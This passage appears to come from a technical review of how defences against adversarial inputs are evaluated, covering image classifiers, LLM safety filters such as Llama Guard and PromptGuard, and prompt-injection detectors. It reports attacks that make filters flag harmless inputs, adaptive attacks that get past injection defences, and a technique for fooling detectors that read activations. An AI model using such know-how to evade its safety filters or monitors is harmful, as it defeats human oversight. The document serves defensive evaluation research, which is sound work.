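Before the attack, the filters flagged at most 0.4% of the pictures. Shi and colleagues used only photographs that Llama Guard had accepted and substituted the unaltered picture for any request that a filter flagged, so this figure isn't an ordinary false alarm rate.

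The attacker can also choose which violation the filter falsely reports. When the attack targeted Llama Guard's category for violent crimes, 80.6% of attempts on harmless pictures succeeded.

The altered pictures fooled filters other than the targeted one at most 3.7% of the time. Simple processing of the picture helped less than it often does for image classifiers when the attack ignores the defence. On Llama Guard at 8/255, JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and average smoothing, the best of three methods, cut it to 61.4%. An attack designed to account for the processing would probably succeed more often.

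### Trading misses for false alarms

When Shire and Kim lowered ProtectAI's threshold from 0.5 to 0.002, its miss rate on the main test fell from 14% to 9%, but its false alarm rate on harmless prompts that resemble attacks rose from 22% to 32%. Better training can reduce both kinds of error at once, as it did for WildGuard and InjecGuard on their designers' own tests.

Whether a filter mostly misses attacks or mostly flags harmless text also depends on the test. PromptGuard 2 missed 63% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's main test and flagged almost no ordinary prompts. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which hides one kind of injection in long documents, the filter missed no attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless papers submitted for review, 41% of the résumés and 95% of the emails. *TRACE* (2026) finds that Google's ShieldGemma filters block far too much safe content, whereas in Young's test the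 9B version accepted 96% of harmless prompts and missed 68% of harmful ones. A filter that is strict on one kind of input may therefore be lenient on another.

Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem when a language model works as an agent and reads a new document at each step of a long task. If a filter flags 1% of harmless documents, and its errors are independent, a task with 30 harmless documents has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore reports both the false alarm rate per document and the share of tasks with at least one flagged harmless document.

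The closest match among the image results is the 2020 test on handwritten digits, where most of the detectors' errors on uncommon inputs were false alarms. The cause looks similar too. Text filters trained on injections tend to learn the vocabulary of injections, much as some image detectors learn closeness to the decision boundary. Each signal works on common inputs but causes false alarms on harmless inputs that share it. However, a search program produced the uncommon pictures, while many of the harmless lookalikes come from people's conversations with chatbots. Shire and Kim chose those prompts by topic, though, so a false alarm rate of 38% on lookalikes doesn't mean that a filter would block 38% of ordinary traffic.

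The evidence is weaker for disguised harmful prompts than for lookalikes, because Shire and Kim tested only oblivious attacks. Fomin cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. The miss rates above are therefore better read as minimums for an attacker who can keep trying.

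## What a fall in defence success shows

A defence success rate is an average over the inputs that the testers chose. If inputs of type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the test set, and the defence handles a fraction $s_k$ of them correctly, the pooled rate is

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The testers choose the shares, so $S$ can differ widely between two test sets even when every $s_k$ stays the same.

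Suppose a detector catches 95% of ordinary attacks and 20% of uncommon ones, and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary benign inputs and 40% of uncommon ones. On a test set that is half benign and half adversarial, its accuracy is 97% if every input is ordinary and 40% if every input is uncommon. Now suppose a company uses it on 100,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks, and uncommon inputs make up the same share of the attacks as of the benign inputs.

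| Share of uncommon inputs | Attacks caught, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 99,000 | Pooled success rate | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 990 | 98.96% | 49% |
| 1% | 943 | 1,376 | 98.57% | 41% |
| 10% | 875 | 4,851 | 95.02% | 15% |

Defence success falls by 57 points between the two test sets, but by 4 points in traffic where 10% of inputs are uncommon. But the pooled rate doesn't show the main practical problem, an almost fivefold rise in the number of false alarms.

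The table's figures are calculated for attackers who use uncommon inputs no more often than anyone else, but an attacker who knows the detector's weakness would use only uncommon inputs. If 1% of the benign inputs and all 1,000 attacks are uncommon, the detector misses 800 attacks instead of 57, while the pooled rate falls only from 98.57% to 97.82%. A defender can estimate the share of each type of benign input from past traffic, but has to assume that attackers will choose the type the detector handles worst.

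### Five causes and their controls

A defence can score lower on a second test set for at least five reasons, and a different control isolates each.

| Cause of the fall | Control |
|---|---|
| The mix of benign and adversarial inputs changed | Measure success for each type and apply the same mix to both sets |
| The testers selected inputs by the signal that the detector uses | Select inputs by some other signal, and compare the detector with a plain threshold on its own signal |
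| The perturbation budget is larger | Compare inputs altered by the same amount |
| The attack is of a different kind | Run the old and new attacks at the same budget under the same distance |
| The defence has a real weakness | Attack the complete defence adaptively, within the limits it claims to withstand |

**Composition** is the easiest to control for, because testers who recorded a separate rate for each type of input need no new experiment. On uncommon inputs alone, the imaginary detector would score 36% if 40% of them were benign, as on NIN in the 2020 test, and 55% if 87% were benign, as on LeNet-5.

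**Selection** is harder to deal with because a detector's failures on inputs chosen to mislead it are real, but their rate depends on how those inputs were found. Selection can also make a defence look better, as it probably did when Zhang and colleagues tested the retrained networks on inputs made for the original network.

The noise budget matters a great deal in the 2020 test, which allowed 0.3 on every data set. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read a handwritten digit after noise of that size, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable. Some of the uncommon pictures in the test may therefore no longer have matched their labels. At 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

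**A new kind of attack** can lower the score in two ways. If its outputs stay within the defence's claimed limits, the earlier score was too high because the earlier attack was too weak. If they go beyond those limits, the claim still holds but covers less than a user might need. DEEPSEC, an early benchmark of many attacks and defences, mixed these cases. Croce and colleagues note that it has been criticised for averaging over attacks, testing defences on threats they had not trained for, and allowing excessively large changes.

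**A real weakness** is the explanation that remains when the other four fail. The 2020 test changed the mix, the selection, the budget and the kind of attack at once, so its pooled figures can't show how much of the fall each change caused.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

The pooled rate, with realistic shares, estimates how often a defence will be right in ordinary use. A claim about security has to allow for an attacker who picks the type of input. If he can produce every adversarial type, the defence's success against him is at most

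$$\min_k s_k$$

over those types, which is 20% for the imaginary detector. It can be lower still, because he can pick a different type for each picture.

Averages can hide large differences in this minimum. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, attacked 30 robust networks using several distance measures. The table shows two of the CIFAR-10 networks, with their robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

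| Network | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | $L_2$, 0.5 | $L_1$, 12 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on $L_\infty$ changes | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 46.6% | 9.1% |
| Trained on all three | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% | 45.2% | 35.5% |

The averages differ by just over a point. An attacker allowed to use any of the three distances would do far better against the first network, although that network leads by 31 points on the standard $L_\infty$ test.

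However, a single very strong attack can determine the minimum. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranked 16 CIFAR-10 models on 180 attacks, and none did better than random guessing in the worst case. That result is a reason to be cautious about claims of general robustness, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the models. The minimum is informative only if the defence could reasonably have to face each attack in the set.

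Random testing can't replace a search for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tries have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker looks for it deliberately.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a different team from that of the 2020 study, measured both kinds of robustness on the same networks. Their average-case measure is probabilistic robustness, the chance that a picture $x$ keeps its correct label $y$ under random noise $\delta$ of at most $\gamma$ per pixel value:

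$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

The noise figures are averages over only the pictures that the network labels correctly without noise, but robust accuracy is calculated over all test pictures. To put everything on one scale, the table shows the noise figures multiplied by clean accuracy. This ignores the few pictures that the network might label correctly only when noise is added. The networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

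| Training | Clean | Random noise, 0.03 | Random noise, 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| On random noise | 94.17% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.34% |

The ordinary network labels about 93% of pictures correctly under light noise and none under attack. A company worried only about slightly noisy cameras could reasonably choose it over the adversarially trained network, which gets nine points fewer right at a noise level of 0.03. With heavier noise, the adversarially trained network does better. The *PRBench* noise figures look more favourable to adversarial training, at 99.63% against 97.64%, because they leave out the pictures that each network gets wrong before noise is added.

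The uncommon inputs from 2020 are much harder than typical noise because KuK searches for them, but they are probably easier than what an attacker could produce using the model's gradients. They therefore fit neither measure.

### Curves instead of a single budget

Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a budget by recording, for each picture, the smallest change that any of their attacks needed. If attack $a$ needs a change of size $d_a(x)$ to fool the network on picture $x$, then

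$$d(x) = \min_a d_a(x), \qquad \rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big[\,d(x) > \epsilon\,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of pictures. The curve $\rho(\epsilon)$ gives the robust accuracy at every budget, so two test sets that differ only in budget are two points on one curve. When Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the 20 networks at different budgets on CIFAR-10 under $L_2$, 17 of them moved by at least five places.

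More attacks, or more steps for each, can lower $d(x)$ but can't raise it. A short test is therefore enough to reject a new network if its curve already lies below an established network's curve after a long test. In one such comparison, 4,000 queries, a third of the full test, were enough. A short test can't show that the new network is better, because its curve may still fall with more testing.

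All the attacks in this set follow gradients. A defence that hides its gradients would therefore look stronger than it is, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge.

### What a RobustBench score covers

AutoAttack is the most widely used approximation of the worst case within a fixed budget. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically. The other two are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. None needs tuning by hand, so different teams can run the same test.

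Croce and colleagues accept only defences for which this test is usually reliable. They exclude networks that have zero gradient almost everywhere, contain random parts, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Pixel deflection and purification with diffusion models are random, so neither qualifies for the ranking.

AutoAttack also warns that its result may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. Square Attack has less information than they do and should rarely succeed where they fail. The warning appeared for a defence that sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, so that small changes to the picture change the output abruptly. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack gave 18.50%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one gave 7.40%. RobustBench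 therefore has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that anyone has found.

### Why a high score still needs an adaptive test

KuK's inputs are unusual but are still oblivious attacks, so how much a score on them shows depends on whether the score is high or low.

A claim of robustness covers every input within its limits, so a low score refutes it if the inputs are within those limits and their true labels haven't changed. Mutation-based detection got only 5.5% of the uncommon inputs on NIN right. This refutes a claim that it recognises adversarial examples of any kind, but not a claim restricted to changes of at most 8/255. A high score shows only that these particular inputs failed to defeat the defence. Distillation scored 96.3% on LeNet-5's uncommon digits, although adaptive attacks had defeated it years earlier.

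Carlini and colleagues consider the adaptive test the most important part of any paper on a defence. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence except secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as fresh random numbers.

Researchers have largely adopted adaptive testing, with mixed results. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* puts the share of defences tested adaptively at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all had passed an adaptive test, yet new attacks got past every one. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. The paper concludes that adaptive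 testing cannot be automated, which is also why a high AutoAttack score doesn't prove that a defence is robust.

One of its techniques applies directly to detectors that read confidence or activations. The attacker picks a natural image from another class and alters their own image until the network's activations at some inner layer match those of the natural one. A detector that reads that layer then finds almost nothing unusual. Testing the 2020 detectors this way would show whether an attacker can deliberately defeat them within an ordinary attack budget.

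Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks that can expose a weak attack:

- Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack succeed more often.
- A larger budget should never make it succeed less often, and an unlimited one should bring it to 100%.
- Attacks without gradients should not do better than attacks with them.
- Thousands of random changes to each picture should not find failures that the attack missed.

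The same gap between fixed and adaptive tests appears with language models. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), prompt injection defences that did well on a fixed benchmark let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. The fixed test had 420 cases, but the adaptive test used a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so part of the difference may come from how those cases were selected.

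### What 20 inputs can show

Results for each type of input often rest on very few examples. If a defence handles a fraction $\hat{p}$ of $n$ inputs correctly, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on inputs of that kind:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

A defence that succeeds on 14 of 20 inputs has a measured success rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 85%. Another defence that succeeds on 18 of 20 has an interval from 70% to 97%, so its 20-point lead is weak evidence that the second defence is better. Even a defence that succeeds on all 20 could have a true rate of 84%. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side of 70% takes roughly 320 inputs.

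Several cells in the 2020 study are this small or smaller. NIN had 22 adversarial examples with both scores low, LeNet-5 had 18 and MobileNet had 5. A perfect result on MobileNet's 5 would give an interval from 57% to 100%. LeNet-5 had only one adversarial example with high PCS and low VRO, and one success in one try gives an interval from 21% to 100%. The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent, which is doubtful for the pooled results because KuK could make up to four inputs from the same photograph.

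A small sample can still refute a strong claim. If a detector that is claimed to catch 95% of attacks catches 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 39% to 78%, well below the claimed rate.

### A reporting scheme

Separate figures for each type of input would let readers apply most of these controls themselves. Researchers who study defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network during training, don't provide them consistently either. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences. The papers often gave too little information about how the defences behave when there is no attack, and almost never tested them against an attacker who knew the defence.

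The table shows a possible format, with invented results for the imaginary detector. The testers choose the threshold on ordinary benign inputs before the test and use it for every row.

| Type of input | Number | Budget, $L_\infty$ | Flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign | 2,000 | none | 1% | 0.6–1.5% |
| Uncommon benign | 200 | 8/255 | 40% | 33–47% |
| Ordinary attacks | 2,000 | 8/255 | 95% | 94–96% |
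| Uncommon attacks | 20 | 8/255 | 20% | 8–42% |
| Adaptive attack | 200 | 8/255 | 5% | 3–9% |

The fixed threshold matters because the AUC for each type can be perfect even when no single threshold works for all of them. Suppose a detector gives ordinary benign pictures scores of 0.1 to 0.2 and ordinary attacks 0.3 to 0.4, while noisy benign pictures get 0.5 to 0.6 and noisy attacks 0.7 to 0.8. The AUC is 1 for both ordinary and noisy pictures. But a threshold of 0.25, which separates ordinary attacks from ordinary benign pictures, flags every noisy benign picture. Whether this is a failure depends on the use. A system that can ask for a better photograph may reasonably refuse a noisy one, but a car's camera system has to work with noisy pictures.

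The column of numbers gives the mix of inputs, so readers can substitute the shares in their own traffic and recalculate the pooled rate. For a classifier without a detector, the "flagged" column would give accuracy instead. The adaptive row should come with the attacker's knowledge, the number of steps and the results of the checks on the attack. The 5% is the figure to quote for security, but it is only an upper bound because a better attack could lower it.
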